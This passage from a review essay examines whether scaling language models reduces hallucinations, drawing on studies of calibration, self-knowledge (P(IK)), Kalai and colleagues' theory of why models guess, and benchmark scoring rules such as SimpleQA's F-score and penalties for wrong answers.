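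These benchmarks rule out avoidance by design, because the model doesn't write an answer. The evaluator calculates the task loss for each listed option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The avoidant share a is therefore zero and the incorrect share i equals 1 − c, so the two-step law also predicts errors. However, it cannot show what the model would do if it were free to change the subject or decline.

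A ladder also requires all its models to be trained with the same recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this requirement by using about 100 models that others had already released. They found that a few underlying capability scores account for most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Models from different families can therefore differ in accuracy at the same training compute, even though accuracy rises with compute within each family.

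### Why the wrong options matter

In multiple choice, a model's answer depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this effect across five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* An evaluator takes the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next, divides it by the total for the listed options, and checks whether the correct option has the largest share. If the correct option's share is 0.4 and three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model is right. If one wrong option has 0.6 instead, the model is wrong, even though the correct option's share is still 0.4.

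For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the grade only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so the shifts do not cancel.

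The study also partly describes how errors scale. As compute grew, the probabilities of the correct option and of the wrong ones typically rose together. This may be because larger models give more probability to anything that looks like an answer, which would fit Ivgi and colleagues' finding that larger base models stray from the task's format less often. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, and leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

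These difficulties cast more doubt on whether correctness rises predictably than on whether it rises at all. On ARC-Challenge, both target models did better than Bhagia and colleagues forecast. The claim that correctness rises is weaker for single questions, because a larger model can miss a question that a smaller one answered correctly, even when the average improves.

### Answers the model has to write

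Most questions people ask come without options. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted laws to problems that a model must solve in its own words. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points in training so that compute covered about five orders of magnitude, and tested them on 128 school-level problems from a set called GSM8K and 128 competition problems from another called MATH. Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. The law for compute is

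−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

with all three constants depending on k. On GSM8K, α rises from about 0.12 at the smallest k to about 0.38 at the largest, and E₀ falls from about 2 to zero.

To test how far the law extrapolates, they removed the models that used the most compute from the fit and predicted the performance of the largest, which had used 2.16 × 10²² operations. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of that compute. In that case, the error levelled off at around 10% of the quantity on the left of the equation for k of 1 and 100. That quantity is a logarithm, so the error in the pass rate is larger. If the true rate is 5%, a 10% error in the logarithm gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. When every model in the fit used less compute than this range, the forecasts got worse and the constants became unstable.

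The law is least informative about errors when k is large. At k = 10,000, a problem counts as solved if a single attempt is correct, so the measure can hide 9,999 failures. Only k = 1 corresponds to c, and the constants look odd there. An E₀ of 2 would cap accuracy at e⁻², or about 14%, regardless of training compute. A second law in the same paper, which treats parameters and tokens separately, gives 3.87 at the smallest k, which would cap accuracy at about 2%. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so neither number can be a limit on language models in general. They describe how the curve bends over the range that Pythia covers.

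### What Anthropic's 2022 models could tell about their own answers

Errors could also fall through u if larger models are better at recognising which questions they will get wrong. The best-known evidence is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens.

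They first tested calibration on multiple-choice questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. When the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model only had to name a letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Accuracy rose with size too, but models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

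Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, however, when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. Of the study's multiple-choice formats, this one is the closest to abstention, because choosing "none of the above" means rejecting every other option.

The next experiments used questions without answer options. The model wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were correct much more often than the model's answers as a whole. This gap widened with model size. Showing the model several of its own attempts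 at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Larger models were better at detecting errors, but models of every size were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when a larger model had written them.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were correct, and trained an extra output on the network to predict that share. The table gives the results for the largest model. AUROC is the probability that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually cannot, so random scores would give 0.5. "Four tasks" means all those listed except the last.

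| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The scores were also well calibrated on trivia. On unfamiliar tasks, they ranked questions better than chance, and AUROC generally rose with model size. But the scores on these tasks were often far too low, and on LAMBADA they were uniformly low. Relevant information in the prompt could also raise the scores. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

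A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy in general. To check, the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only the other model got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.48 and 0.41. The scores therefore depend partly on the particular model, but gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 suggest that they mostly reflect general difficulty.

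### Calibration of base models since then

Later work complicates the idea that calibration comes with scale. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open-ended questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group had the right answer.

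Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately with a phrase or a sentence. Size made no significant difference to calibration, and models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as the rest. Calibration was also unrelated to accuracy, which the researchers used as a proxy for scale because many developers do not publish their training details. The researchers note that earlier studies found calibration improving with size on multiple-choice questions, and that they did not find this improvement here.

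The proposed explanation for good calibration is based on the pre-training loss. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would lower the loss, so pre-training should already have made this adjustment if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn when the network can work out, before it writes the first word, how its answers are likely to be distributed. The network can do this when naming a capital city, but not when doing a long calculation. As this explanation would predict, the base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Tuning with reinforcement learning or similar methods can also damage calibration, as a later section describes.

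The trend with scale depends on how calibration is defined. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how varied a model's text is with how well the model predicts human text, and finds that the mismatch shrinks as a power of model size. Its theory predicts an exponent of about −0.10 for stories and −0.33 for program code, and the fitted slopes are fairly close. At those rates, ten times the parameters would remove about a fifth of the mismatch for stories and more than half for code. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a base model's loss falls when its probabilities are corrected after training. For six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, each of four corrections reduced the loss by less than 0.2%, and the reductions did not shrink steadily with size. In another family, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the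 reduction from two of the corrections shrank with size, from 0.12% to about 0.02%.

Whether larger base models are better calibrated depends on the question format and on how calibration is defined. The best evidence is that small models are already calibrated on open-ended questions, which are the most relevant to wrong and avoidant answers.

A calibrated model can still know very little, so that is less damaging to the argument than it may seem. A model that gets 5% of the questions right and has an average confidence of 5% may be perfectly calibrated. Scale increases the number of questions on which high confidence is justified. The effect on errors depends on how the model uses its confidence. For example, two perfectly calibrated models might be given 100 questions. The smaller model has a confidence of 90% on 20 questions and 10% on the other 80, while the larger one has 90% on 60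 and 10% on 40.

| Illustrative case | c | a | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, answers everything | 0.26 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Larger model, answers everything | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Small model, answers only if confidence is above 50% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Larger model, answers only if confidence is above 50% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

If both models answer everything, the larger one makes far fewer errors. If both abstain when unsure, errors are rare, but the larger model makes three times as many because it attempts three times as many questions and both models get 90% of their attempts right. Even with perfect self-knowledge, errors fall with scale only if the larger model is also surer, and right more often, on the questions it chooses to answer.

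### Invented packages and false facts

Two studies of tuned models measured false content directly and found less of it in larger models. The first concerns software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. A language model asked for a program that stores passwords safely might import a package called "securehashlib", which does not exist. An attacker who notices that the name recurs can register it and fill the package with harmful code.

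Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, asked 11 models for code in Python, JavaScript and Rust. They combined seven ways of asking with 13 tasks and repeated each combination five times, for 455 responses per model and language. The hallucination rate, the share of responses that refer to at least one non-existent package, ranged from 0.22% (a single response) to 46.15%. It correlated at −0.54 with the number of parameters, so larger models tended to invent fewer packages.

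The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for this correlation, which matches a calculation that treats each model's results in the three languages as separate observations, 33 in all. But the three rates for one model are hardly independent. Averaging them first gives a correlation of −0.67 across the 11 models, with a p-value of about 0.02. Leaving out GPT-4o, whose size is only an outside estimate, changes little. The trend therefore holds under a stricter test, though the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

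Size also poorly predicts how often a particular model will invent packages. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so in 15% of responses, and the version with 70 billion did so in 23%. The study also included two models that other companies made by further tuning the larger version. Dracarys had a rate of 13%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron had a rate of less than 2%. All three have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from tuning. Scores on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, correlated more strongly with the hallucination rate (−0.79) than size did, which supports the view that competence reduces errors. But scores on another programming test, MBPP, had a correlation of only −0.29.

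Neither correlation shows what replaced the invented packages. A response passes if it imports real packages or none, so the rate measures only i.

Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *C-FAITH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on a Chinese benchmark they built, with 60,702 items drawn from 1,399 documents, mostly encyclopedia entries. The items are written-answer, multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. GPT-4o judged whether each written answer conflicted with the correct one, so an admission of ignorance should not count as a hallucination. Within the two model families that the paper compares by size, the hallucination rate fell as size increased in every format.

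| Model | Written answers | Single choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 41.9% | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41.2% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 32.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.8% | 41.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 56.7% | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 44.9% | 19.2% | 23.2% |

(For written answers from the 14-billion model, Zhang and colleagues print 58.06% in one place and 41.94% in another. The two add up to 100, and the higher number appears to be its accuracy.)

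The simple version of the argument applies to the single-choice and true-or-false columns, where the model has to pick an answer, so higher accuracy means fewer errors. The column for written answers is stronger evidence, because a model could have avoided the question there, and errors still fell. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, however, they fell by less than one point. The step from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, which left the size unchanged, reduced errors in written answers by 12 points, slightly more than the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters did. Something other than parameter count can evidently reduce errors as much as a large increase in size.

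Zhou and colleagues found that errors did not fall with compute among tuned models, which seems to contradict both studies. This may be partly because their sample included small tuned models from 2022 that still avoided many questions, whereas the models in these two studies are from 2023 or later. If these newer models attempt nearly every question, as GPT-4o did on SimpleQA, any gain in accuracy must come mostly from fewer errors rather than less avoidance. Neither study reports avoidance separately, so this is a guess.

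### Having the signal and using it

Another objection to the premise about self-knowledge is that a signal inside a network does not change an answer unless something connects the two. Anthropic's researchers had to ask a second question to get P(True), and add and train a new output to get P(IK). Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 50 answers and counting how often each occurred. An ordinary user sees one answer without any of these confidence estimates.

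A tuned model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence as a number. The results below are for the Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

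| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.66 |

Calibration error, in the third column, fell in larger models because their accuracy rose towards a level of stated confidence that hardly changed. Typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on every test, so the fall is not strong evidence that larger models know their limits better. The last column shows that stated confidence was little help in picking out wrong answers. In the extreme case, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the questions right, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.51).

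Shen also tested whether this confidence could safely be used to decide when a model should answer and when it should pass the question to a person. The rule had to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that no more than 20% of the answers given would be wrong. Of 22 combinations of model and test, three met this standard, all with Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. Two of the three were on ARC-Challenge, where the models were accurate enough to answer almost everything anyway. No combination met the standard when the limit was 10%.

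Whether a model uses its knowledge sometimes depends on how a question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly names lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claims ignorance when the words "Do you know the answer?" come before the same question. In another example, the model admits that it does not know when asked directly, but invents a detailed answer when asked whether it knows. After further training with a method called ESMA, the model named lignite under both wordings of the first question and declined to answer under both wordings of the second.

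## The view that training incentives, not scale, set the error rate

A model that answers "lignite" to one wording of a question and abstains on another has the same knowledge both times. Kalai and colleagues argue that whether an uncertain model answers or abstains depends largely on how developers train and grade it. They first explain why pre-training produces a model that makes errors even if the training text contains none, and then why later tuning has not removed those errors. Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces a *Nature* article of the same name by the same four researchers.

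"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its lead author Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the date three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why a base model makes errors

A language model that responds "I don't know" to everything never makes errors, and neither does one that only recites sentences from error-free training text. But neither is a good model of language in general, which is the goal of pre-training. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what errors a model must make if it fits its training text well.

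They compare generating text with a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to decide whether a piece of text is valid or an error. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it counts an item as valid if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The main result is

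err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid items. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to items above the threshold and those items' share of the training distribution. When the model responds to questions, |V| and |E| count the valid and erroneous responses to one question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about 0.005.

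The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. In the second, the model gives valid items probabilities below the threshold. If these items make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. When δ is small, the model also gives about 30% of its probability to items below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid items, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must go to errors.

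Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so training would already have made that adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models in much the same way. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misclassifies about half of them, and when δ is small, the formula gives an error rate close to 100% on those birthdays.

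Whether scale helps depends on what causes the errors. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of", it cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. A better model removes such errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A person's birthday, however, follows no pattern that a larger network could learn. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues write that spelling errors disappear with scale, while errors about rare, arbitrary facts do not.

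### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three people with a local obituary. The singleton rate is 3/10. (It counts statements, so it is 30% even though three of the five people appear once.)

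This step uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. In the example, about 30% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people missing from the training text. A calibrated base model states dates for such people about as often as the sources do, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Even if the model remembers all three obituaries perfectly, they matter because they indicate how much else is missing from the training text.

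With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on N training examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance, and it makes the bound useless for small samples. It is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for 100 million. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20% in this case, so the bound cannot be much improved.

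The formula for the minimum error rate includes neither parameter count nor compute. Training a larger network on the same text leaves the singleton rate unchanged. In this limited sense, the theory supports the view that scale does not set the error rate. However, a model can make many more errors than the minimum, and scale may reduce the errors above that minimum.

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another. Many facts follow a partial pattern (a name often hints at a nationality), and a model could do better on those.

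An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied to models that generate statements without a prompt and did not cover abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that framework is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid text from errors directly.

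Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier bound by controlling how often facts appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records that the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. The slope is less than 1 partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. Errors also rose with the singleton rate in four older transformer models (T5 and GPT-2 variants) that they fine-tuned on invented biographies. The exact relation varied with model type and capacity, so the singleton rate predicts the direction of a change in errors better than its size.

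Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in fine-tuning reduced the smallest T5 model's errors by about 40%, with little change in its accuracy on prompted questions. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased errors, and early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. They suggest that repetition makes a model generate more of the facts it has high confidence in. That helps when the subject is left open, as it was in these tests, but a user's question determines which fact the model has to provide.

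### When a guess pays

The second half of the argument concerns post-training, when developers could teach a model to abstain. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever

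p > k/(1 + k).

If a wrong answer carries no penalty (k = 0), the confidence threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected reward. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (k = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. With k = 9, the threshold is 90%.

A calibrated model given 100 questions illustrates the effect on the three outcomes. Its confidence is 95% on 40 of the questions, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30. The last three columns show its total score under each penalty.

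| Illustrative policy | c | a | i | u | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 59 | 18 | −310 |
| Answer above 50% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 56 | 42 | −70 |
| Answer above 90% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 38 | 36 | 20 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its error rate ranges from 2% to 41%. Each policy outscores the others under the penalty it suits.

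The rule also limits errors at every scale. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, its error rate on the questions it attempts will average less than 1 − t. With k = 9, that means less than 10%. With k = 0 there is no such limit, and only greater accuracy can reduce errors. The view that scale reduces errors by adding knowledge is therefore correct for a model that always guesses, but the model always guesses because of its training incentives.

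### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, which amounts to k = 0. The nine include GPQA, the graduate-level science questions that Zhou and colleagues drew on; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. It can give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a "fair" response that contains false statements. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which rewards guessing even more.

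Suppose a benchmark asks for 1,000 birthdays that a model doesn't know. If the model guesses every time, it can expect about three points and 997 errors. A ranking by accuracy would still put it ahead of a model that always abstains, which gets no points but makes no errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question, and suggest targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Setting k = t/(1 − t) in the rule above gives a threshold of t. The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

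The researchers want these targets added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more hallucination test would have little influence beside hundreds of accuracy tests. They also want the targets to be explicit. If the penalty for errors is hidden, the ranking of models depends on its size, since a higher penalty favors models that abstain more, and developers have no obvious way to agree on the right number. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting when it abstains. An auditor could check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and errors at different targets.

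Telling a model to answer only when it is confident will not be enough if the model cannot follow that instruction. DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday after being told to respond only if it knew, and Shen found that the stated confidence of small tuned models barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A confidence target in a benchmark would work mainly by giving developers a reason to train models to follow such instructions.

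### How SimpleQA scores three outcomes

To combine the three grades of SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, into one number, Wei and colleagues used an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy (c) and attempted accuracy (c/(c + i)). This simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + c + i).

The F-score gives some credit for caution, but it still encourages guessing. One more attempt raises F if its chance of being right is greater than F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of success. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loophole and credit Kalai with pointing it out. Their alternative subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, as in the rule above. The table compares the two scores for three of the models they tested. The last column uses k = 1 and is calculated from their results.

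| Model on SimpleQA | c | a | i | F-score | 100 × (c − i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.289 | 0.350 | 0.361 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.382 | 0.010 | 0.608 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 0.427 | 0.092 | 0.481 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score but scores clearly lower when each error subtracts a point (k = 1). All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested score below zero with that penalty, so a program that never answered would have beaten them all. The questions are deliberately hard, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of them are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or have several correct answers.

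The same study offers some evidence that models guess despite having a usable sign of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models each question 100 times and recorded the most frequent answer. In every model, the more often that answer recurred, the more likely it was to be right, and for o1-preview the frequency roughly equalled the accuracy. GPT-4o abstained on only 1% of the questions, even though its frequencies helped indicate which answers were doubtful.

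When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, its reasoning models abstained more often than its GPT-4o models. *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognise questions they cannot answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained about as rarely as GPT-4o, so the ability to reason cannot fully explain the difference.

### Nearly equal accuracy, very different error rates

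In their post, Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The first three columns are OpenAI's figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | c | a | i | u = i/(a+i) | c/(c+i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

With these numbers, the identity i = (1 − c) × u gives 0.78 × 0.33 = 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.76 × 0.99 = 0.75 for o4-mini. The first factor is almost the same for both, so nearly all of the difference in errors comes from u. A model with o4-mini's u would have to answer about 74% of the questions correctly to make as few errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

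On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. A very small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. The models tie when each wrong answer loses about 0.04 of a point, and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads at any larger penalty.

This comparison is good evidence that errors can fall steeply without a gain in accuracy, but weaker evidence about the cause. The two models belong to different generations, and OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes or which training changes made the newer one abstain.

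Kalai and colleagues also use the post to reject the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinating. They write that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how far its knowledge goes. This is the easiest possible case for a small model, because on a general test every model knows some of the answers and has to work out which ones. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that even small base models are well calibrated supports the claim, but Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are better at predicting their own success, which counts against it.

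Greater ability does not remove the incentive to guess either. Some questions have no answer that a model could find, so accuracy on realistic questions will stay below 100%. A model with a search engine must still guess or abstain when its search fails, and a benchmark with k = 0 still rewards guessing.

### Whether scoreboards drive training

Kalai and colleagues infer the effect of benchmarks from how the benchmarks are scored, but did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. A benchmark score can change a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between versions, and the paper does not document how often they do. The post on OpenAI's website says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but give developers a motive to build models that guess.

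Developers evidently have some freedom to choose how often their models abstain. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same public benchmarks in 2024, but Claude 3 Haiku avoided most of SimpleQA's questions and GPT-4o-mini avoided almost none. OpenAI later released a model that abstained on about half. If the benchmarks determined these rates, the rates would be much closer together.

A defender of the argument can reply that incentives put pressure on developers, and that some resist it at a disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models state that admitting uncertainty is better than giving information that may be wrong, yet o4-mini guessed almost every time. Experiments that change the reward during tuning (covered in a later section) test the effect of incentives more directly than comparisons of finished products do.

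### What the bound implies for models that may abstain

The bound on base models already counts "I don't know" as a valid response. But a base model with a small δ gives that response only about as often as it appears in its training text, so the model will rarely abstain if such responses are rare there.

A tuned model can abstain more, and the bound then stops constraining its error rate. For a model that always abstains, δ equals the share of training responses that give an answer. The singleton rate cannot exceed that share, so the lower bound on the error rate is zero or less. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program that used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

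Such a program is miscalibrated only in that its outputs no longer match the training text. It could still accurately separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. The theorem explains where errors come from in pre-training, but a finished chatbot's error rate depends on what developers do after that stage.

The theorem also cannot settle the dispute over small base models. Kalai and colleagues mostly exclude nonsensical output from their analysis. They show that the bound still holds if err includes nonsense as well as plausible falsehoods, but it then applies only to the sum of the two. A larger model could produce less nonsense and more falsehoods while that sum stayed the same. The bound neither predicts nor rules out the shift from avoidance to error that Zhou and colleagues reported.

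### Whether users want abstention

Kalai and colleagues consider errors worse than abstentions, but they present no data on what users prefer. The right penalty for an error depends on the use. Someone looking for the title of a half-remembered film may welcome a guess with a 20% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty k below 0.25. A doctor checking a dose would want a k far above 9. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each application, but they consider this impractical for a shared benchmark.

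Too high a penalty also gives useless models good scores. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36 on AA-Omniscience, which sets k = 1 and cites this argument.

A model can also express doubt without refusing to answer. It could reply that Kalai's birthday is "sometime in autumn", leave out a detail it is unsure of, or ask what the user means. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" answers a "false trichotomy", though they consider it better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

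Even good data on users' preferences would be hard to interpret. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' second survey often marked wrong answers as correct, and a user who does not notice an error has no reason to prefer an abstention.

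## Whether the avoidance of base models is real

Zhou and colleagues' finding on base models depends on what counts as avoidance. If much of a small model's avoidance consists of failed attempts to answer, a larger model's wrong answers partly replace another kind of failure, and some of the rise in errors comes from how the responses were labelled. People who hold either of the two rival views could then accept the measurements without accepting that scale makes models less cautious.

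### Three kinds of avoidance

Zhou and colleagues count three kinds of output as avoidant. Only two are deliberate: epistemic abstention ("I don't know") and ethical refusal. The third, non-conforming output, fails to answer the question. For example, a base model asked to add 24,427 and 7,120 might write another exercise. The base models tended to produce non-conforming output, and tuning shifted the mix towards epistemic abstention. Zhou and colleagues welcome this shift, but they found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the general drop in avoidance. They give no percentages for the three kinds in the main text.

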